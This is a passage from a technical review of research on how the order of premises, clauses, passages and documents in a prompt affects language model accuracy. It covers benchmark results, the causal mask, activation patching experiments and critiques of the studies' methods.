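Reshuffling alone changed accuracy by at most 1.4 points. A small change was expected, because the first prompt and the reshuffled one both list the sentences in random order, so even a very order-sensitive model would average about the same score on each. Model Q, from the earlier scoring example, is 75% accurate under every ordering, yet its answer to every problem changes with the order.

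The changed answers are more informative. GPT-4.1 changed its answer on 7.4% of the puzzles when they were reshuffled and on 3.6% when the prompt was identical, so order accounts for 3.8 points. The corresponding figure for GPT-5 is 2.6 points. Rewording the sentences did several times as much damage as reshuffling them, and reshuffling the reworded sentences had almost no further effect.

These puzzles probably understate the effect of order, because a single sentence is enough to answer them. The question always concerns the two people at the ends of the line, so if it asks about Heather and Michelle, and one sentence puts Heather in front of Charles, then Heather must be at the front. A model that uses this shortcut doesn't have to follow the chain from person to person, so the order of the sentences hardly matters. Chen and colleagues' puzzles, by contrast, required applying up to 12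 rules in sequence.

Accidental clues can also distort order tests. In an earlier version of the benchmark, the program introduced the people by name in the same order as the queue, which gave away the answer. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 90.5% on those prompts and 77.3% once the researchers shuffled the names. A forward list of premises can contain a similar clue, in which case some of its advantage comes from the clue rather than from easier reasoning.

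Jiang and Zhai also ran GPT-5.4 with different amounts of thinking. The second prompt here both reworded some of the sentences and reshuffled them all:

| Thinking effort | Accuracy on first prompt | Accuracy on second prompt | Changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 20.8% |
| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 4.0% |
| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 1.6% |
| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 0.6% |

At high effort, the two changes together altered only 0.6% of the answers, so order alone can't have had much effect. The reworded prompts took an average of 3,455 thinking tokens, against 2,052 for the originals. When the line grew to 2,048 people, GPT-5.4's accuracy at high effort fell to 94.0% on the first prompt and 65.0% on the second. Order is unlikely to explain the gap, because both prompts list the sentences at random and the only systematic difference between them is the wording.

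### Reordering premises written in ordinary English

Queue puzzles have one fixed format, whereas *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes its problems from three existing logic benchmarks, in which a model reads a few premises and judges whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown. Its method, logic-grounded metamorphic testing, changes a problem in a way that can't affect the correct answer and checks whether the model's answer stays the same, so it needs no answer key. The researchers tried 20 such changes on six models, including reordering the premises, which they tested on 200 problems.

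| Change to the problem | GPT-5.2 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | o4-mini | DeepSeek Reasoner | DeepSeek Chat | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premises reordered | 20.0% | 8.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 16.5% |
| One premise repeated | 17.0% | 12.5% | 14.0% | 20.0% | 19.5% | 12.5% |
| Irrelevant premise added | 18.5% | 8.5% | 11.5% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 16.0% |
| Properties and relations renamed | 34.5% | 35.2% | 25.0% | 38.5% | 34.5% | 36.5% |

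The figures are the share of problems on which the model changed its answer. The large effect of order that the first row seems to show, even in the newest models, is probably mostly background variation. Repeating a premise, which does not reorder the others, changed answers on 15.9% of problems on average, compared with 14.8% for reordering. The researchers did not send identical prompts twice, so it is unknown how often these models change their answers when the prompt stays the same. They also used a language model to turn the altered logical formulas back into English, which may have changed the wording of some problems as well as the order.

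The researchers checked a sample of 360 changed answers from all 20 tests and found that only five came from a bad translation or a misread output. That rules out one source of false alarms, but the check was not designed to catch random variation.

The problems may also be too short for order to matter much. The examples that Zhou, Li and colleagues print have four or five premises, and GPT-4-turbo was already close to perfect on shuffled proofs of four rules in 2024.

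Thinking did not help here, although it did with the queues. DeepSeek Reasoner, which is trained to think, changed its answer after reordering about twice as often as DeepSeek Chat. Across all 20 changes, DeepSeek Reasoner changed its answer 20.7% of the time, and 29.4% of the time when asked to reason step by step. This may be partly because researchers switched off random sampling for the other models, but the interface for thinking models does not allow it.

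The problems are also less clear-cut. In one, Tom is a citizen of Lawton Park, a neighbourhood in Seattle, and the model must judge whether he is a citizen of Washington. The benchmark's answer is "unknown", because no premise places Seattle in Washington. A model that reasons for longer has more chances to switch between using only the premises and also using common knowledge, whatever the order of the premises.

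### Clause order in satisfiability puzzles

*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) compares an orderly list of clauses with a shuffled one. It is the closest of the newer tests to Chen and colleagues' logic experiment. It uses 2-SAT, a standard computer science problem that asks whether a set of clauses can all hold at once. Each clause says that at least one of two things holds, as in "Either A is false or B is true (or both)". A model that answers yes must also give a value for every variable, and a program checks the values.

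The researchers tested four open reasoning models: Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. They compared the order in which their program had generated the clauses with a random permutation, in four families of puzzles. Order made a statistically significant difference in every family, though the evidence was weakest (p = 0.035) for puzzles built around a loop of implications that ends in a contradiction. The p-values do not measure how large the differences were.

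Shuffling hurt performance on the Backbone family. These puzzles use pairs of clauses to fix the value of some variables. For example, "either X is true or Y is true" and "either X is true or Y is false" together force X to be true, whatever Y is. Shuffling separates the clauses in each pair, which are together in the original order, so a model has to search for the matching clause.

In the EquivalenceCore family, shuffling helped. These puzzles also consist of pairs. "Either P is true or Q is true" and "either P is false or Q is false" together mean that P and Q have opposite values. Es-sebbani and colleagues suggest that a run of related clauses can form a misleading local pattern that leads a model to commit early to the wrong structure unless shuffling breaks up the run. This is possible, but it is hard to reconcile with their remark that all the models correctly identified the equivalences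 when the clauses were in their original order. Separating paired clauses made one family harder and the other easier, so an orderly list is not always best for a model.

They also tested whether the position of a crucial clause matters. Puzzles in the MonoBridge family have two independent groups of clauses and a single clause that connects them. The first group is easy to satisfy by making all its variables true and the second by making all its variables false, but the connecting clause can conflict with those choices. A solver that reads from the top and fixes values as it goes would have to revise its work if the connecting clause came late. Moving that clause through the list had no significant effect. According to the researchers, many of the models begin by restating the puzzle as an unordered set of constraints, a kind of copying that thinking makes possible.

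Some of the measured effect could come from output length limits. The researchers counted an answer as wrong if the model reached the limit before finishing, which happened on 30.5% of prompts for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14.9% for Phi-4-reasoning, 1.3% for Qwen3-Next-80B and none for GPT-OSS-120B. If shuffled clauses make a model think for longer, some apparent reasoning failures may be unfinished answers.

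Premise puzzles are also a fairly mild test of order. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) gave models lists of instances with different labels, arranged in set patterns. For every model, accuracy on the best and worst patterns differed by at least 40 percentage points, and for Gemma 4 26B and Llama 4 Maverick by around 90. The models generally did best when the majority instances came first. When the majority came in the middle, accuracy often fell below random guessing. The gap between the best and worst patterns is always larger than the average effect of shuffling, but that doesn't fully explain a gap of 90 points.

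### Programs that run against the reading order

In *The Curse of Verbalization*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) started from the hypothesis that a problem is easier for a language model when the text presents information in the order the solution uses it.

Their first test uses Befunge, an obscure programming language in which a pointer moves from cell to cell across a grid. The symbols `<` and `>` send the pointer left or right, so each program determines the order in which its parts run. Befunge is rare on the internet, so a model is unlikely to have memorized the answers. For each of five patterns of movement, the researchers generated 200 programs that fit on one line and print at most five characters. They then asked GPT-4o what each program would print.

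Two of their examples show the difference:

- `>"foo",,,@` runs from left to right. The letters in quotation marks go onto a pile in the order f, o, o. Each comma prints the letter on top of the pile and removes it, and `@` ends the program. The output is "oof".
- `<@,,"bar"` sends the pointer left at once. It leaves the line at the left edge and comes back in at the right end, so the letters go onto the pile as r, a, b. The two commas print "ba".

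GPT-4o did best on programs that run only from left to right, and next best on those that run right and then turn back. It did much worse on programs that start from the right-hand end or cross the line several times. Adding solved examples to the prompt, up to 128, improved its scores.

These results fit the hypothesis, but also a simpler explanation. In the examples the researchers print, the pointer wraps from the left edge to the right in all three hard patterns and in neither of the easy ones. A model that did not reliably apply this wrap-around rule would fail on just those three. GPT-4o did comparatively well on programs that run right and then turn back, even though these also use their cells against the reading order.

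### Mathematics problems in solution order

Zhou, Zou and colleagues then turned to ordinary mathematics, using GSM8K, the competition problems in the MATH benchmark, and the 2023 and 2024 papers of AIME, a difficult American school competition. They kept only problems that present at least three pieces of necessary information in a different order from the reference solution.

GPT-4o rewrote each problem in two steps. It first listed the conditions in the order the reference solution uses them. Then, given the original problem and this list but not the solution, it rewrote the problem with the conditions in that order (the aligned version) or in the opposite order (the reversed version). The tested models attempted each version k times, where k was 5, 10 or 15. Pass@k is the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, and major@k is the share on which most attempts are correct.

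| Model | Problems | Aligned, compared with original | Reversed, compared with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | GSM8K | Better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | MATH | Better | Slightly better in places |
| GPT-4o | AIME | Better | Slightly better in places |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | AIME | Better | Worse |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MATH and AIME, with a limit on length | Better on pass@k, marginal on major@k | Worse on pass@k, marginal on major@k |

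Alignment raised major@k in all four settings without a length limit. On AIME it also raised pass@k, so a model could solve some problems it had never solved before. Reversal lowered scores by less than alignment raised them.

This asymmetry is a problem for the hypothesis, since reversing the solution order should do clear damage if order is the only thing that differs. But the rewriting changed more than the order. GPT-4o restated every problem around the conditions that the solution needs, which may have made some problems clearer. That would explain how a reversed version could sometimes beat the original, but no version rewords a problem while keeping its original order. The aligned and reversed versions went through the same rewriting, so the gap between them is a better measure of the effect of order than the gap between aligned and original.

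Even that gap partly reflects a hint about where to start. The rewriter didn't see the solution, but it received the order in which the solution uses the conditions and arranged the problem to match. The hint could help a lot on AIME, where choosing an approach is much of the work. The aligned scores therefore show how much a model gains when someone who knows the solution arranges the problem, not how much it loses on a problem in a typical order. The researchers also left out problems that were already in solution order, which probably makes the gap larger than it would be across all the problems.

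The results for DeepSeek-R1, the only model in this test trained to think at length, are the weakest. On pass@k, the aligned versions scored highest at every length limit, followed by the originals and then the reversed versions. On major@k the differences were marginal, and on MATH there was no clear pattern. The two scores can diverge because a small change in the success rate on a hard problem can change pass@k much more. If a model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts, its chance of at least one success in 15 attempts is $1 - 0.95^{15}$, or about 54%. If rewriting raises the success rate to 8%, that chance rises to 71%, while a majority of correct attempts remains practically impossible.

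R1's thinking was also tightly limited, to 256 or 512 tokens on MATH and 2,048 or 4,096 on AIME. 256 tokens is about 200 words. Zhou, Zou and colleagues wanted to find out whether alignment would let the model solve problems with less thinking, but it did not help more at the lower limits. R1 might still recover from an awkward order when it can think without a token limit, as GPT-5.4 nearly always did on the queue puzzles.

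### The verbalization habit

To explain these results, Zhou, Zou and colleagues propose that answering a question is a process of verbalization, in which the model must choose the order in which to mention parts of the input. People usually discuss things in the order they came up, so a model trained on human text learns to do the same. This habit is harmless in most conversations, but in mathematics and programming the useful order is often different, and the model starts its calculation with whatever comes first in the problem. They call this the curse of verbalization. Their explanation resembles Chen and colleagues' remark that models tend to apply rules in the order listed, but it also attributes the tendency to the training text.

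They tested the idea on problems with no solution, so that mathematical knowledge couldn't influence the order. A program generated sentences with the shape of GSM8K and MATH problems, and the researchers replaced the nouns with made-up words from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*, which gave statements such as "chumble is playing plumbus is 0.75". Twelve models each answered 300 of these. For each answer, the researchers compared the sequence of odd words in the problem, $P$, with the sequence in the answer, $A$:

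$$\text{flexibility} = \frac{\text{edit distance}(P, A)}{\max(|P|, |A|)}$$

The edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other. A score of 0 means that the model used the words exactly in the order given. The researchers then compared the average scores with each model's rank in coding and mathematics on LMArena, a public leaderboard:

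| Model | Mathematics rank | Coding rank | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 2 | 3 | 0.788 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8 | 18 | 0.758 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 28 | 0.730 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72 | 87 | 0.590 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18 | 21 | 0.559 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 147 | 143 | 0.502 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 152 | 163 | 0.425 |

Across all twelve models, higher flexibility correlated with better rank (0.87 for coding and 0.85 for mathematics). Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the clearest exception, ranking much better than expected from its flexibility.

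The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the score also rises when a model writes more. Zhou, Zou and colleagues reply that the formula divides by length, and that reversing "abc" to "cba" scores 0.667 while writing "aabbcc" scores only 0.5. But a model that repeats the words in their original order three times, "abcabcabc", also scores 0.667. Thinking models often go over a problem more than once, so they can earn a high score without reordering anything. The three highest scorers are all thinking models, and without them the correlation across the other nine falls to about 0.7.

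The words also had meaning for at least one model. In its sample answer, DeepSeek-R1 identifies the cartoon and tries to recall how a plumbus is made, so the words appear in a new order for reasons unrelated to mathematical skill. And stronger models differ from weaker ones in size, age and training, any of which could affect both the flexibility score and the rank.

All of these models read from left to right, yet they differ widely in how closely they follow the order of the text. The habit explanation accounts for this difference, which the left-to-right design alone cannot explain. The other factor could be the training text, as Zhou, Zou and colleagues propose, training in thinking, or the model's size.

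Other evidence suggests that current models can handle disordered text when it already contains the steps they need. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shuffled the lines of model-written reasoning and asked models for the final answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1 did not change. This task is easier than reasoning from shuffled premises, since finished reasoning often states the answer or comes close to it. Any trouble from order is more likely to arise while a model is working out the steps than while it is reading them.

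Order can affect a model's internal states even when its answer stays the same. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, gave 16 small open models lists of facts such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2 and asked for a result such as G(F(3)). Each of 100 problems appeared in the same 50 orderings. Tao then measured how far apart the models' average internal states were for different orderings, relative to the variation between problems in the same ordering. This separation was greater in more accurate models, with rank correlations of 0.86, 0.73 and 0.62 in three versions of the task. In the hardest version, the correlation was no longer statistically significant after Tao controlled for model size. Models that cope well with reordering may therefore do so by keeping track of the order rather than ignoring it.

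Permutation tests of this kind measure the size of the effect but can't determine its cause. Either a habit learned from the training text or the causal mask could make a model do better when each premise comes just before the step that needs it. Separating the two explanations requires changing the training text or the mask, and these tests change only the prompt. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) examined the architecture and identified the mask as the main cause of a different order effect, that of placing the answer options before the passage they refer to.

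## Experiments inside the model: what the causal mask blocks

The causal mask partly explains why order affects language models. When researchers lift it, or repeat part of the prompt so that the mask no longer blocks relevant information, models recover some of the accuracy they lose when the order is bad. But the mask blocks something in every order, so it can't explain on its own why one order works better than another. Most of this evidence comes from moving a reading passage within a multiple-choice prompt, and much less comes from shuffling premises.

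### A worked case

In this example, a prompt contains the fact "A is true", the rules "if A then B" and "if B then C", and a question about whether C is true. The table shows what the mask would allow the internal state at the end of each sentence to contain, not measurements from a real model.

| Position | Forward list | State could contain | Fact last | State could contain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
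| 1 | A is true | A | If B then C | C, if B |
| 2 | If A then B | B | If A then B | B, if A; C, if A |
| 3 | If B then C | C | A is true | A, then B, then C |
| 4 | Is C true? | Yes | Is C true? | Yes |

In the forward list, the state at each rule can already contain the rule's conclusion, because the model has read everything needed to derive it. The model predicts its answer from the final token, which only has to find C. When the fact comes last, neither rule's state can contain B or C as an established conclusion, and the mask prevents the model from updating those states after it reads the fact. The states from the fact onward must find the rule that uses A, obtain B, find the rule that uses B and obtain C. The final token must complete any of these steps that the states before it have not.

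Each look-up takes a layer, because a state reads only from the layer below. Vompa and Tammet (2026) illustrate this in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* with the fact A and the rules "if A then B" and "if A and B then C", where only the first rule can have applied after one layer. Forward order needs as many layers as putting the fact last, but it spreads the work over several states, with one look-up each, instead of leaving it to a few tokens.

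A model can also combine rules before it reaches the fact. Its state at "if A then B" can incorporate the earlier rule "if B then C" and so encode "if A then C". Vompa and Tammet call this rule synthesis. Each round of merging halves the length of a chain, so a chain of 16 single-condition rules needs about four rounds. With several conditions per rule, the number of possible merged rules can grow exponentially. Putting the fact last should therefore make a problem harder, but not impossible, for a model that answers without thinking.

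### Moving the passage to the end

The most thorough test of the causal mask is *Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, July 2026). It tested 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models took four multiple-choice reading tests: LogiQA (logic questions from the Chinese civil service exam), SciQ (science), and RACE-M and RACE-H (English exams from Chinese middle and high schools). They chose one of four letters without generating any reasoning first. Their average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5% when it came after them. Every model did worse with the passage last, by between 10.0 and 18.6 points.

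Ok and Lee considered three explanations. One is that the model is less familiar with the other order because training text usually puts the passage first. They compared nine models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a raw text predictor to act as an assistant, and found gaps between the two orders of 14.7 and 14.1 points. Adding five solved examples in the unusual order raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. They conclude that training data is not the primary cause, but these tests don't fully support that conclusion. Raw models have also read a lot of text that puts a passage before its questions, so the similar gaps rule out only instruction tuning as the source. Five examples may also be too few to change a habit learned from trillions of tokens.

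There is good evidence against another explanation, that the models forget the options when the passage comes last. This order puts the options in the middle of the prompt, where models often lose track of information. But when asked to repeat the options word for word, the models succeeded 94.7% of the time with the passage last and 93.5% with it first.

Ok and Lee favour the causal mask as the explanation. When the options come first, their states cannot depend on the passage. With the passage last, the models scored almost the same as they did with no passage. Ok and Lee also estimated how strongly each token influenced the answer by calculating how much a small change to it would alter the output. The passage accounted for 0.797 of the total influence when it came first and 0.335 when it came last. Some influence is expected even when the passage comes last, because the final token can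 attend to it in either order.

One of their results doesn't fit the mask explanation well. The gap was 22.4 points when the correct answer was option A, but 9.9 when it was D. Ok and Lee suggest that the gap is smaller for D because D is closest to the passage. But the mask blocks attention to a later passage from D just as completely as from A. Either distance matters in some other way, or the models tend to choose D when they are unsure. The paper does not separate these possibilities.

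The gaps were larger on the tests with long passages (24.8 points on RACE-M and 20.8 on RACE-H) than on LogiQA (6.2) and SciQ (7.3). Length may be the reason, but the tests also differ in how much the answers depend on the passage. Without seeing the passages, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 92.7% on SciQ and 58.2% on RACE-M.

### Models that read differently

If left-to-right processing causes the gap, models that read the whole prompt at once should not have one. The table shows average accuracy on the four tests. An encoder-decoder model such as Google's Flan-T5 reads the prompt without a causal mask, then writes its answer from left to right. An encoder-only model such as BERT fills in a missing word using the text on both sides. FalconMamba has no attention, but it reads strictly from left to right and compresses what it has read into a running state. Dream, a diffusion language model,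 fills in masked tokens over several rounds.

| Model | Reads the prompt | Passage first | Passage last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 autoregressive transformers | Left to right | 69.3% | 54.5% | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (one of the 21) | Left to right | 81.9% | 65.5% | 16.4 |
| FalconMamba-7B | Left to right | 72.2% | 54.0% | 18.2 |
| Flan-T5, four sizes | All at once | 68.0% | 65.7% | 2.3 |
| Dream-7B | All at once | 77.6% | 78.0% | −0.4 |
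| Six encoder-only models | All at once | 21.7% | 21.7% | 0.0 |

Ok and Lee cite the encoder-only models' zero gap as evidence that the causal mask produces the order effect, but these models can't do the task. A model that guesses among four options is right about 25% of the time in either order, so the zero gap is uninformative. Ok and Lee dismiss a set of small Mamba models for the same reason, since those models averaged 24.4% with the passage first.

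Flan-T5 and Dream are much better evidence. Both score far above chance, and Dream scores 16 points higher with the passage than without it, so it clearly uses the text. The instruction-tuned version of Dream has a gap of 1.5 points. These models also differ from the other 21 in how they were trained, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the mask's effect.

FalconMamba's large gap shows that the cause is not specific to attention. Qwen3-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model that mixes standard attention with a faster variant, has a gap of 20.1 points on LogiQA, the only test for which Ok and Lee report its results. The broader explanation is that a left-to-right model, with or without a mask, can't revise what it has computed about earlier text.

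### Changing the states directly

Comparisons between models leave many differences uncontrolled, so Ok and Lee also intervened in the 21 autoregressive models. They tried three changes that don't involve thinking:

- Blocking: with the passage first, they prevented the option tokens from attending to the passage. Accuracy fell from 69.3% to 42.5%.
- Activation patching, which means copying internal states from one run of a model into another: they ran each question in both orders and, in the middle and later layers, replaced the option states from the passage-last run with those from the passage-first run. Accuracy rose from 54.5% to 60.5%.
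- Repeating the options after the passage: the second copy can attend to the passage. Accuracy rose from 54.5% to 62.8%.

Averaging the per-model results by family shows that the first two changes had uneven effects:

| Change in accuracy, in points | All 21 | Llama (6) | Qwen (11) | Gemma (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking, passage first | −26.8 | −12.6 | −40.1 | −11.5 |
| Patching, passage last | +6.0 | −1.0 | +9.2 | +7.5 |
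| Repeating options, passage last | +8.2 | +7.7 | +7.4 | +11.2 |

The paper's main text reports similar drops from blocking in all three model families (25.3 to 28.1 points), but in the per-model results most of the drop comes from Qwen. Blocking also lowered accuracy more than the bad order it was meant to imitate, to 42.5% compared with 54.5% when the passage came last. On SciQ, Qwen2.5-3B scored 97.8% with the passage first, 93.3% with it last and 24.5% when Ok and Lee blocked the attention. A model that had only lost access to the passage would not fall to chance on questions it can nearly always answer without it. Blocking probably disrupted these models in some broader way, so the 26.8-point drop overstates how much they depend on the options attending to the passage.

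Patching gives more direct support, because it adds exactly what the mask blocks and changes nothing else in the prompt. It closed about 40% of the gap on average, but it didn't help the Llama models, whose gap is about as large as the other models'. Either the Llama models don't store much of the passage's evidence at the options, or states copied from a different position in the prompt don't work well in them.

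Repeating the options helped all 21 models and required no change to their internal states. The repetition also puts the options right before the model's answer, which could account for some of the gain.

Thinking should help too, because tokens that a model writes after the prompt can attend to both the passage and the options. When Ok and Lee asked the models to think step by step, the gap shrank from 14.7 to 7.5 points, but accuracy fell in both orders. It fell from 54.5% to 50.6% with the passage last, and by more, to 58.1%, with the passage first. The absolute figures with and without thinking aren't comparable, because Ok and Lee used the text the model wrote to score the first and the probabilities of the four letters to score the second. The paper also gives a limit of 16 output tokens for all its experiments. If that applied here, the models had almost no room to think.

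Gemini 3 Flash gives a much clearer result. Ok and Lee turned off its built-in thinking and tested it with and without a request to reason step by step:

| Gemini 3 Flash | Passage first | Passage last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 87.4% | 75.5% | 11.8 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 92.9% | 90.9% | 2.0 |

Thinking raised accuracy in both orders, but by nearly three times as much with the passage last. The result also shows the gap is not confined to small models. Even without thinking, Gemini could make some use of a late passage, since it scored above the 66.4% it got with no passage.

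### What the formal claim establishes

Ok and Lee state the mask's effect as an equation. If $x_1,\dots,x_T$ are the tokens of the prompt and $h_t$ is the state at token $t$, then

$$h_t = f_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the function that the model computes. Now let the prompt consist of a question $Q$, then options $O$, then a passage $C$. The states at the options are $h_O = f_\theta(Q, O)$, which does not include $C$. It follows that

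$$I(h_O;\, C \mid Q, O) = 0$$

The left-hand side is the mutual information between the option states and the passage, given the question and options. It measures how much information the option states contain about the passage beyond what is already in the question and options. It is zero because the states would be the same whatever passage came next.

The equation holds for any left-to-right model, however capable. It constrains the states at the options but not the final answer, because the state at the final token, $f_\theta(Q, O, C)$, depends on the whole input. Ok and Lee acknowledge in a remark that a perfect model could compare the passage with the options at the final token and lose nothing. They argue that current models are not good enough at this, so the final step becomes a bottleneck.

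The idea of a single-step bottleneck goes too far, though. When the passage comes last, its own tokens come after the options and can attend to them. The state at a sentence in the passage could therefore already record that it supports option B, long before the final token. In each order, the mask prevents one side from seeing the other:

| Order | Option states | Passage states |
|---|---|---|
| Passage first | Can depend on the passage | Cannot depend on the options |
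| Passage last | Cannot depend on the passage | Can depend on the options |

The equation doesn't determine which order is worse. The models do better with the passage first, though a person might well prefer to see the question first and read the passage with it in mind. In a further test, Ok and Lee dropped the options and asked 10 models to answer in their own words using SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about short passages. The score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100, was 61.2 with the passage first and 49.5 with the question first. So the mask explains why order can matter, but the direction of the effect must also depend on what models learned to do with the states they have. This is consistent with the previous section's explanation that models pick up habits from the order of their training text.

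### Better models can keep orderings apart

In the study of function look-ups described in the previous section, Tao found that the more accurate models represented the orderings more distinctly. This might seem surprising, since one might expect a good reasoner to minimize the differences between the states that different orders produce. Each list in that study contains several distracting chains of facts besides the facts needed for the answer.

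Tao's measure is a signal-to-noise ratio. For each model, let $h_{t,p}$ be the state for problem $t$ in ordering $p$, averaged over all the tokens of the prompt before the model writes anything. Let $\mu_p$ be the average state for ordering $p$ over all $T$ problems, and $\mu$ the average over all $P$ orderings. In each layer,

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p}\lVert \mu_p - \mu\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{PT}\sum_{p}\sum_{t}\lVert h_{t,p} - \mu_p\rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

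The numerator measures how far apart the orderings are, and the denominator measures how much the states vary between problems in the same ordering. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. For example, suppose each state is a single number, and two problems give 1 and 3 in one ordering and 5 and 7 in another. The two orderings average 2 and 6, and the overall average is 4. The numerator is 4 and the denominator is 1, so the ratio is 4. Tao averages this ratio over all layers.

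The table compares the models' ranking on this measure with their ranking on accuracy. The adjusted figures control for the number of parameters, because larger models might both reason better and have more distinct states.

| Version of the task | Facts in the list | Rank correlation | Adjusted for model size | p-value after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps, four distracting chains | 10 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.0002 |
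| Two steps, seven distracting chains | 16 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.009 |
| Three steps, four distracting chains | 15 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.078 |

The adjustment weakens the correlation in every version. Tao suggests the three-step result is least certain because most models did poorly on those harder problems, so small differences in accuracy had a large effect on the ranking.

The ratio can also rise because a model's states vary less from one problem to another, which shrinks the denominator even if the model doesn't separate the orderings any further. Tao points out that, because the measure averages over the whole prompt, it may mostly capture where each line sits and not which facts depend on which. The correlation suggests that order-dependent states, which the mask makes unavoidable, are compatible with getting the answer right, but it doesn't show that tracking order helps a model reason.

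### From passages to shuffled premises

Ok and Lee moved whole blocks of a prompt rather than shuffling premises. The equation applies to premises too, since a rule's state can't depend on a fact that comes later, but their numbers do not apply to premise order. A premise problem has many possible orderings, and in each one the mask hides later premises from earlier ones. A model that reasons step by step can also copy out the premises in a new order, as the small gap that remains for Gemini suggests.

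Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind the 2024 premise-order study, ran the closest test of the worked case in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave models facts such as "A is True, B is False" and logical expressions such as "not A or not B", and asked for an immediate answer of true or false. The facts came either before or after the expressions. Some problems needed one step, and others needed an intermediate result first.

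| Model | Steps | Facts first | Facts last | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 86.4% | 79.1% | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2 | 87.6% | 69.8% | 17.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1 | 92.6% | 88.3% | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2 | 82.7% | 61.7% | 21.0 |

The drop is much larger for two-step problems than for one-step problems, as the worked case predicts, because putting the facts last postpones every step of the derivation until after them. An unfamiliar format would probably hurt one-step problems too, though perhaps less. Two other models did not show a clear effect. Over all problems, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 63.9% to 60.3%, and Mistral 7B rose from 65.1% to 66.7%. Guessing would score about 50%, so neither model had much accuracy to lose.

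Chen, Yan and colleagues also patched states between pairs of prompts that differed only in the truth value of one fact. With the facts first, copying the state at the end of an expression transferred useful information in the middle layers. With the facts last, copying it had no effect because the two prompts, and therefore their states, are identical up to that point, as in Ok and Lee's equation.

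A further experiment removed the information about the facts, the expressions or the question one layer at a time. In both orders, the facts mattered mostly in the early layers, the expressions in the middle and the question late. These stages spanned fewer layers when the facts came last, which fits the idea that the model then has to do more in fewer layers. The analysis covers only problems the models solved in both versions of a pair. For Qwen3-8B, that was 75% of the problems with the facts first and 54% with them last.

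In *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025) changed the mask itself. They used questions from MuSiQue, each of which needs two to four documents, and mixed these with distracting documents for a total of up to 20. They put the useful documents in the order of the reasoning, in reverse order, or in their original, random order. They also fine-tuned eight Qwen and Llama models on about 20,000 such questions, once with the ordinary causal mask and once with a mask that let all prompt tokens attend to one another but still kept answer tokens from attending to later ones.

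| Eight models, average | Accuracy, original order | Forward minus backward |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with the causal mask | 49.4% | 4.3 points |
| Fine-tuned without it in the prompt | 52.6% | 1.6 points |

Lifting the mask reduced the order effect by more than half and made the models slightly more accurate. The training questions had no systematic order (their Kendall's tau with the forward order was about 0.002), so the advantage of forward order can't come from forward lists in the training examples. These results are the most direct evidence that the mask contributes to sensitivity to the order of evidence.

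The causal mask does not fully explain the effect of document order. Before fine-tuning, order barely affected the causal models, even though they had the same mask. Flan-T5, whose encoder has no causal mask, scored an average of 3.2 points higher on forward than on backward order across five sizes. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its training data, since other encoder-decoder models didn't show the pattern.

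The effects on MuSiQue are small, perhaps partly because models can often answer without following the chain. On three-step questions where the model did not already know the fact in the first document, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B answered 57.7% correctly with all the documents and 54.4% without the first one.

Position in the prompt could also explain some of these results. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) attributes accuracy on questions of this kind to where each document sits in the prompt, and finds that the distance between documents has little effect. A model fails if any necessary document is in a position it tends to overlook. Huang and colleagues, however, found that distance did matter for models without fine-tuning. Reversing the useful documents changes which one is in the overlooked position, so an order effect in long prompts can come from position as well as from the mask.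 Chen, Chi and colleagues ruled this out for the 2024 logic puzzles by moving the whole block of rules, but only for one model and in short prompts.

Vompa and Tammet tested the causal mask on logic rules like those in the worked case, using small transformers that they trained from scratch. Each problem lists facts and rules and asks whether a statement follows. The researchers shuffled the facts and rules in every problem so that no model could learn a preference for forward lists. Across 16 combinations of design choices, models in which every token of the problem could attend to every other were more accurate than models with a causal mask, by 8.4 points (±7.1) when they answered at once and by 6.0 points (±4.9) when they wrote out their reasoning. The margins are wide, so the sizes of these differences are very uncertain. Because the test measures only average accuracy on shuffled lists,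 it shows that a causal mask makes shuffled rules harder to use, but not that it makes a model prefer one order to another.

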